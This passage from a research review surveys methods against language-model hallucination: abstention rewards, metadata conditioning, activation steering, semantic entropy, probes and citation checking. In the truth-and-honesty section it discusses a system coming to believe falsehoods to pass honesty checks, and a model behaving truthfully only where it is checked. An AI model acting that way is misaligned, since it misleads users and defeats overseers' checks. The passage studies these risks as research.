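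Results on unfamiliar subjects show why several measures are needed. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B only on mathematics and tested it on SimpleQA, where it was right about 6% of the time. The chance that it gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 56% to 70%. The model's calibration error fell from 82 to 46 points, similar to that of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Wu and colleagues conclude that calibration is a skill that transfers between subjects.

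This is some evidence of transfer, but the model was still badly overconfident. If it had abstained whenever its confidence was below 50%, it would have made the right choice on 54% of the questions, compared with about 94% if it had abstained on all of them. At least 40% of its responses must have been wrong answers with a confidence of 50% or more.

He and colleagues found a similar weakness on SimpleQA-Verified, a revised version of the test. Their 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on attempted questions fell short of the requested level by 38 points on average, compared with 39 after ordinary training. The model abstained more and so gave fewer wrong answers, but the answers it still gave were hardly more reliable. He and colleagues suggest that errors on such questions come mostly from missing facts, so confidence can do little to separate right answers from wrong ones. That would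 be a serious limitation, since missing facts are also the main cause of hallucination in Kalai and colleagues' theory.

Three-way rewards have transferred better in at least one case. After training on factual questions, Wei and colleagues' model solved 84.6% of the GSM8K maths problems, up from 83.0%, and abstained on only 2.7%. In Damani and colleagues' experiments, however, one model practised on 500 worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty before it was trained on mathematics. It was the best calibrated, but its accuracy on other datasets was 43.8%, below the base model's 47.8%.

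All these methods also depend on the grader. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a valid answer can fail an exact-match test because it is missing from the list of accepted answers. Damani and colleagues used exact matching on HotpotQA. If a grader rejects 10% of right answers, then at a threshold of 0.9 even a model that is certain of its answer gains nothing on average by giving it. If a grader accepts 20% of wrong answers, then at a threshold of 0.75 a model gains on average by answering when it is only 69% confident. High thresholds therefore require very accurate graders. When Wei and colleagues regraded their results with three different language models, the rate of wrong answers on CRAG varied only from 18.2% to 20.2%, but graders that agree can share the same mistakes.

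### Rewarding truth and rewarding honesty

Scoring can reward truth, by checking answers against the facts, or honesty, by checking them against the model's beliefs. Evans and colleagues argue that standards for AI should focus on truth, partly because evaluators can check whether a statement is true without settling what the model believes. Another reason is the danger of what they call strategic delusion. If a system gains by saying something false and is checked only for honesty, it has an incentive to come to believe the falsehood. It would then pass the check while still misleading people.

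Perfect truthfulness is impossible, so "Truthful AI" (Evans et al., 2021) proposes that AI systems avoid negligent falsehoods, which are false statements that AI systems of the time should have recognised as too likely to be false. The standard would rise as systems improved. Applying it would not require tracing a statement's consequences to prove that it harmed someone.

Under this standard, a model that said Sydney is Australia's capital because it had learned this from unreliable documents would be negligent even if it were honest, because other current systems can easily identify the error. A model that stated a random birthday as fact would also be negligent. But a model that repeated a convincing fabricated poll before anyone had exposed it might not be negligent, if no current system could have recognised the fraud.

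Damani and colleagues' reward combines the two aims. The term q² rewards accuracy, and the term (c − q)² penalises any gap between the model's stated confidence, c, and the chance that the grader will accept its answer, q. If the answer key wrongly named Sydney, the model would earn the most by naming Sydney with full confidence. Evans and colleagues raise a political version of this problem. They propose institutions to judge disputed statements and certify AI systems, but warn that governments or others could capture these institutions and use them for censorship or propaganda. To reduce this risk, they suggest that standards target only egregious falsehoods, that AI systems remain free to propose unconventional theories, and that past rulings carry limited weight.

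### Whether these rewards answer the charge of indifference

If the answer key is accurate, these rewards depend on the truth, because changing the facts would change which answers earn points. The trained models' answers also depend on the truth, at least on subjects close to their training. On competition mathematics, He and colleagues found that raising the threshold from low values removed many wrong answers while the number of right ones hardly changed. That could happen only if the decision to answer depended on something related to whether the answer was right.

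Someone who shares Frankfurt's view could reply that the developers have only changed what they reward. On this account, the model avoids false statements because it loses points for them, just as a politician gets his figures right because journalists will check them. The same model will guess freely if the prompt sets the threshold at zero. That is weak evidence of indifference to truth, though, because a person who guesses when told to is not claiming to know the answer.

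The politician comparison is harder to dismiss, but it implies that a model will behave well only where its answers are checked. Wu and colleagues rewarded their model only for mathematics, yet its confidence also became somewhat more informative on factual questions. However, nothing in that experiment encouraged the model to give a false answer. A harder test would put a model trained with these rewards in Liang and colleagues' simulated shop, where the true answer about a television can disappoint the customer.

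## Changing training data, reading internal signals and checking sources

Rewarding a model for admitting ignorance can change when it answers but does not change pretraining, where the loss treats reliable and unreliable documents alike. Some researchers change pretraining itself. Others keep the trained model and use its internal signals to correct or flag its answers, or check them against outside sources.

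### Telling a model where its documents come from

In ordinary pretraining, a model is given the text of a web page but not its address, so it has to infer from the text alone whether the page is a biography of Apple's Tim Cook or a joke about him. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the website's name, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each document for the first 90% of training. They computed the loss only on the document, so the model could use the name to predict the text but did not have to predict the name. They left the names out of the last 10% because a model trained with them throughout did badly without them.

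A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained this way on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7% on ten benchmarks. Ordinary training reached 55.7% on the same amount of text and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%. Most of the benchmarks test general knowledge and common-sense reasoning, so this is mainly a gain in efficiency. On TruthfulQA, the benchmark most relevant to truth, accuracy rose from 35.2% to 38.5%. The difference is about 27 of 817 questions and comes from a single training run of each kind. Ordinary training on 240 billion tokens scored 37.8%.

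Replacing each website's name with a random string worked just as well. The model therefore benefited from being shown which documents came from the same website, not from anything the name suggests about reliability. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment, the tags that taught a model to absorb more from a reliable source were also random strings, but the training questions showed which tag to rely on. Gao and colleagues suggest that their model may have learned to prioritise useful sources, or may only have organised what it learned more efficiently, but they don't know which.

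Labels also let a user request a kind of source. On a test of common-sense questions, the model scored 60.9% when the prompt began with the address of a trivia website, 54.7% with no address and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. The model in the Canberra example likewise answers differently in atlases and forum posts. Gao and colleagues also describe earlier work that labelled text with human preference scores so that a user could later ask for high-scoring text, but people can prefer false text.

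Labelling can also do harm. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports that, in experiments with artificial languages, labels made models worse at identifying the kind of text from a short passage. This is plausibly because a model that always sees the label gets less practice at inferring it. If the same happens with ordinary text, it could matter for chatbots, because many questions are short.

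*Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) instead gives each training document an identifier and trains the model to name the document that supports its answer. The test measures whether the model names the right document, not whether its answers become more accurate. A model could pass by answering that Sydney is the capital of Australia and correctly naming the forum post that contained the error. The citation would still help a user who knows the forum is unreliable.

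### Filtering text and rewarding accuracy

Developers can also remove unreliable documents from the training data. In Gao and colleagues' comparison, training on the 70% of documents that a classifier rated highest raised the TruthfulQA score from 35.2% to 37.8%. But such classifiers rate the quality of text, so a well-written falsehood can pass. Even with a perfect filter, a model could still make up facts that no document mentions, such as a person's birthday.

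Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, changed what the training score measures. They divided documents into pieces of 128 tokens and had a Llama 2 model with 1.4 billion parameters write 16 continuations at each step. A much larger model compared each continuation with the real one and gave it 1 point if it contained no hallucination, 0.5 if it possibly contained one and 0 if it definitely did. It also scored the quality of the writing. Training then made the best continuation more probable relative to the worst.

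The model's average on a set of factuality tests rose from 42.3 to 57.6. More ordinary training on a carefully filtered collection raised it only to 44.0. But the larger model that gave the rewards also graded most of the tests, so some of the gain may come from learning to write answers that this grader scores highly. The multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA need no grader, and scores on them rose less, from 22.4% to 27.7% on one and from 35.9% to 42.5% on the other.

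The grader was also instructed to assume that the original document was accurate, although it could use its own knowledge too. If the document is a forum post that names Sydney as Australia's capital, a grader following these instructions could mark Canberra as the hallucination. The reward therefore depends on the truth only as far as the documents and the grader are right.

A third change to pretraining aims to stop common facts from crowding out rare ones. If "Brand A's shoes are red" appears in the training data 1,000 times as often as "Brand B's shoes are blue", a model may learn to answer "red" for any shoes. In *PretrainRL*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) ask a base model to complete a fact, collect its most probable wrong answers, and train it to make these less probable relative to the right one. At the same time, they keep training it on the right answer as ordinary text. The table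 gives accuracy on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many rare facts.

| Model | Before | Ordinary further training | PretrainRL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.1% | 30.0% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.3% | 38.5% | 48.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.7% | 13.4% | 50.2% |

For the two Qwen models, ordinary further training alone would have produced about two-thirds of the gain. When Qwen3-4B was trained only on the comparison between right and wrong answers, without the ordinary loss, its accuracy fell to 9.7%. The combined loss distinguishes true from false only because the researchers supplied facts they already knew to be true. Supplying known facts is practical when training on a database of facts, but much less so when training on billions of unchecked web pages.

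### Steering a model while it answers

Probes can often classify statements more accurately than the model's own answers would suggest. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tried to use this information to change the model's answers. Their method works on attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. They joined each TruthfulQA question to true and false answers, trained a separate probe on the output of each head, and selected the 48 heads with the most accurate probes. The most accurate probe was right 83.3% of the time.

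While the model writes, the method adds the same quantity to each selected head's output at every token:

shift = α × σ × θ.

Here θ is the direction from the head's average output for false answers to its average for true ones, σ is the standard deviation of its outputs along that direction, and α sets the strength of the shift. Li and colleagues set α to 15. The shift does not depend on the question, so developers can build it into the model permanently, and it adds almost no computation to each answer.

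The main score on TruthfulQA multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model that never commits to an answer scores poorly. Steering raised Alpaca's score from 32.5% to 65.1%. For Vicuna, another assistant, it raised the share of truthful answers from 55.6% to 88.6% but lowered the share of informative ones from about 93% to 84%. Stronger steering made a model reply "I have no comment" more often.

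Steering applies the same shift for every question, so the shift cannot contain the answer to any of them. Any improvement must come from information the model already had or from a change in how it answers, such as contradicting the question more often. The second explanation is a serious possibility on TruthfulQA, where "no" is often right. LLaMA 7B improved less on other tests, from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions and from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA. On TruthfulQA, it scored 49.5% with example answers in the prompt and 43.5% with steering when both methods used the same small share of the questions.

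Most later methods change where, when or how strongly to steer. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) points out that steering every answer equally can spoil some that were already right, and uses a probe to decide whether to intervene. *Distributional Surgery for Language Model Activations* (2025) describes LITO, which generates answers at several steering strengths and selects the one it predicts to be most accurate.

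The reported gains on TruthfulQA vary widely. With the method in *REAL* (2025), the share of truthful answers from Qwen2.5-7B rose from 57% to 81%, but only 40% of its answers were informative. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) reports an improvement of about 17% in the combined score for Llama 3 8B, with more than 96% of answers still informative. *LinEAS* (2025) reports gains of at most about 5% and 7% on multiple-choice questions. Results on TruthfulQA are weak evidence of how well these methods work on obscure facts, which cause many of the errors on newer benchmarks.

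Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, found no benefit from steering. They tested seven models with up to 7 billion parameters on 500 trivia questions, steering along a probe's direction at six strengths, and no wrong answer became right. They steered only one layer, at the position just before the answer began, whereas Li and colleagues steered many attention heads at every token. It is also odd that steering corrected no answers, because almost any disturbance that changes a model's answers should turn a few wrong ones right by luck. The intervention may therefore have had little effect on the answers. The result is good evidence against this simple form of steering but weaker evidence against other forms.

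### Asking the same question ten times

Another signal can be measured without access to a model's activations. A model that is guessing often changes its answer when someone repeats the question. To measure this, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample ten answers to a question and, as Nakkiran and colleagues did, group those that mean the same thing. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other.

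In the simplest version, p is the share of the answers in a group, and the semantic entropy is the sum over all groups of

−p × ln p.

If the ten answers fall into groups of six, three and one, the three terms are 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23, which add up to about 0.90 nats. The total ranges from 0, when all ten answers have the same meaning, to 2.30 nats, when all ten have different meanings.

Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, the method had an average AUROC of 0.790, meaning a wrong answer had higher entropy than a right one 79% of the time. Entropy calculated from the wording alone scored 0.691, because it also rises when a model could phrase the same fact in several ways. Asking the model whether its answer was true, with alternatives for comparison, scored 0.698. Grouping can go wrong. When a model dated the launch of a television service sometimes to 1998 and sometimes to 1 October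 1998, the method counted these as different answers and wrongly flagged a hallucination.

Farquhar and colleagues limit their claim to what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change for no good reason. A model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, for example, may name the right protein on one attempt and a slightly different one on the next. An error has an entropy of 0 if the model repeats it every time, just as a consistent correct answer does. A model from the second Australian collection that answers "Sydney" ten times out of ten would therefore look completely reliable.

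### Detectors for long answers

A long answer may mix dozens of true and false claims, so a single score for the whole answer is of little use. Farquhar and colleagues divided biographies written by GPT-4 into claims. For each claim, they had a model write questions that the claim would answer, then measured the entropy of new answers to those questions. This worked better than asking the model whether a claim was likely to be true, but it requires many extra answers for every paragraph.

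Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built a detector for invented details that runs while the model writes. They had Claude search the web for the names, dates, citations and similar details in thousands of long answers and mark which ones it could confirm. They then trained probes to predict these labels from the activations at each token. The better version also adds a small number of trainable weights to the model. For Llama 3.3 70B, the table gives the AUROC and then the share of invented details the detector catches when it wrongly flags 10% of real ones.

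| Test | Semantic entropy | Simple probe | Probe with added weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long factual answers (LongFact) | 0.71, 39% | 0.87, 65% | 0.90, 72% |
| Long medical answers (HealthBench) | 0.60, 26% | 0.87, 65% | 0.91, 71% |
| Short trivia answers (TriviaQA) | 0.81, 55% | 0.95, 86% | 0.98, 95% |

A detector this accurate would still be annoying to use. In an answer with 100 details, of which 10 are invented, it would flag about seven of the invented details and nine of the real ones, so most of its warnings would be false. When the researchers used it to block doubtful answers on SimpleQA, reducing errors by a worthwhile amount also blocked about half of the correct answers. Errors in the labels also limit the detector's accuracy. When the researchers tested the labelling method on errors they had inserted, it found 81% of them and wrongly marked 16% of the unchanged details.

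A probe trained on one model detected invented details almost as well in another model's text as in that first model's own text. This makes it doubtful that the probe mainly detects a signal that only the writing model has when it makes something up. The probe may instead respond to whether the model processing a claim recognises it, whoever wrote it. This explanation is supported by the fact that probes on larger models did better, and that all the probes detected small models' errors more easily than those of large models.

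In long answers, semantic entropy is worse at detecting false claims that follow another false claim. In *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026), Chakrabarti separated the first false claim in a run from those that immediately followed it. Across four Qwen3 models, the later claims were nearly four times as common, but their semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower. Chakrabarti's explanation is that the model continues from text that now includes the invented detail. The model's uncertainty rises when it invents the detail and halves within about a token, although a larger model's predictions would still disagree with what follows.

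He also concludes that bigger models are less reliable, but his figures do not support this in the ordinary sense of "reliable". On long factual answers, the smallest Qwen3 model's estimated error rate rises from 63% to about 72% over the course of an answer, a relative increase of 14%. The largest model's rises from 11% to about 28%, a relative increase of 153%, but the largest model is still far more accurate than the smallest at the end. The figures do support having a detector check more closely whatever follows a probable error.

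Probes do not always do best in other comparisons. Farquhar and colleagues' method beat a classifier trained on activations, and a simple score based on token probabilities beat the probes in the five largest models Roy and colleagues tested. Obeso and colleagues trained on about 25,000 labelled answers, many of them long, while Roy and colleagues had only 500 short questions. This may explain much of the difference between their results. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets and found that the results depended on the task and the model. Access to a model's internals improved the best achievable results but did not reliably help, and collecting the evidence a detector needs often took up much of the resources used.

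### Finding, reading and citing sources

All methods that read a model's own signals are limited by what the model has learned. Retrieval supplies documents when a question is asked, so the model can answer from a text instead of from memory. This can also introduce new errors. The model may fail to find the right page, cite a page that does not exist, find the right page but misstate its contents, or attach the wrong citation to a correct fact.

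Search has helped most with the first kind of error. On HalluHard, it removed most of GPT-5.2's bad references to research papers, but about half of the model's claims were still not supported by the sources it cited. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction and notes that tests of deep research agents, which search many pages and write a report, usually check whether a source supports a claim but not whether the cited URL exists.

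The paper also collects earlier results on whether cited pages support the claims they are cited for. On one set of 100 research tasks, the cited page supported the claim 78% of the time for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. On another set, drawn from requests to the search company Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) reports citation accuracy of 40% to 80% across systems.

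*From Fluent to Verifiable* argues that these agents fail because they generate citations to make a text plausible, not because a particular passage led them to the claim. This is close to the charge of bullshit, applied to citations. It may describe some cases well, but if it were the whole explanation, a system would be unlikely to choose a supporting page 94% of the time. Some failures also have technical causes, such as the PDFs that models in HalluHard could not open.

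Misplaced citations are also common. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the citation directly after a claim supported it in 30% to 46% of cases, and that a different page cited in the same answer supported a substantial share of the other claims. A reader who checks only the nearest link would wrongly conclude that the model had made those claims up. Finding the right page also takes the searching that a citation is supposed to save.

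Results vary between studies partly because of how citations are checked. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) points out that the reported share of unsupported citations depends on which automatic checker the researchers use as well as on the system they test. It proposes controlling how much an imperfect checker misses. People first label a sample of citations, and the researchers then use that sample to set the checker's threshold.

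In the standard form of this technique, if people have identified 99 unsupported citations, a checker whose threshold is set to flag 90 of them will on average catch at least 90% of new unsupported citations, provided that the new citations resemble the sample. This holds even for a bad checker, but a bad checker can meet the target only by also flagging many good citations, and someone has to read them all.

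### Checking one claim at a time

Claim-by-claim checking divides an answer into simple statements, searches for evidence on each and judges whether the evidence supports it. *DeepFact* (2026) compares several such methods on research reports. Older programs, which judge a claim from short search extracts, were right at most 58.5% of the time, partly because they called a claim unsupported whenever the search failed. General research agents reached 69.1%, but tended to accept a source on the right topic even if it did not support the exact claim. A checker that made further searches for the technical details a claim depended on reached 83.4%. *DeepFact* introduced both this checker and the test, so the checker's advantage may be smaller on other tests.

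More searching alone does not guarantee better accuracy. When one of the general agents searched more deeply, its cost rose from 18 to 28 cents per claim and its accuracy slipped from 69.1% to 68.3%. Even at 18 cents, checking a report with 100 claims would cost $18, which is reasonable for a legal brief but too much for a casual question. Checking claims in groups reduced the cost of the best method with little loss of accuracy.

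A detector that takes little compute could select which claims get a more demanding check. Farquhar and colleagues suggest something similar, using high semantic entropy as a reason to search for evidence. This approach would still miss confident errors, because they would never trigger the search.

### What each remedy needs and which claim it addresses

| Remedy | What it needs | Main cost | Claim of indifference it addresses |
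| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source labels in pretraining | Website addresses | Almost none | None directly, though labels may help a model distinguish sources internally |
| Accuracy rewards in pretraining | Known facts or a strong grader | Generating and grading text during training | Indifference of the objective |
| Steering | Labelled answers and access to activations | Almost none for each answer | Indifference of the output |
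| Semantic entropy | Repeated answers | About ten extra answers per question | Indifference of the output, if the system acts on the score |
| Trained detectors | Labelled answers and access to activations | Mostly the labelling | Indifference of the output, if the system acts on the score |
| Retrieval and claim checking | Reliable sources | Several searches per claim | None directly, since the answer depends on sources and not on the model's own distinction |

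The remedies also catch different errors. Semantic entropy should detect an invented birthday, because the date changes from one attempt to the next, and a claim check should fail to confirm it. If a model had learned from nearly all its documents that Sydney is the capital of Australia, repeated answers would not expose the error, and a probe probably would not, but checking an atlas would. The fabricated Wedgewood polls are harder to catch, because even a careful claim check would have marked the figures as supported before the firm confessed.
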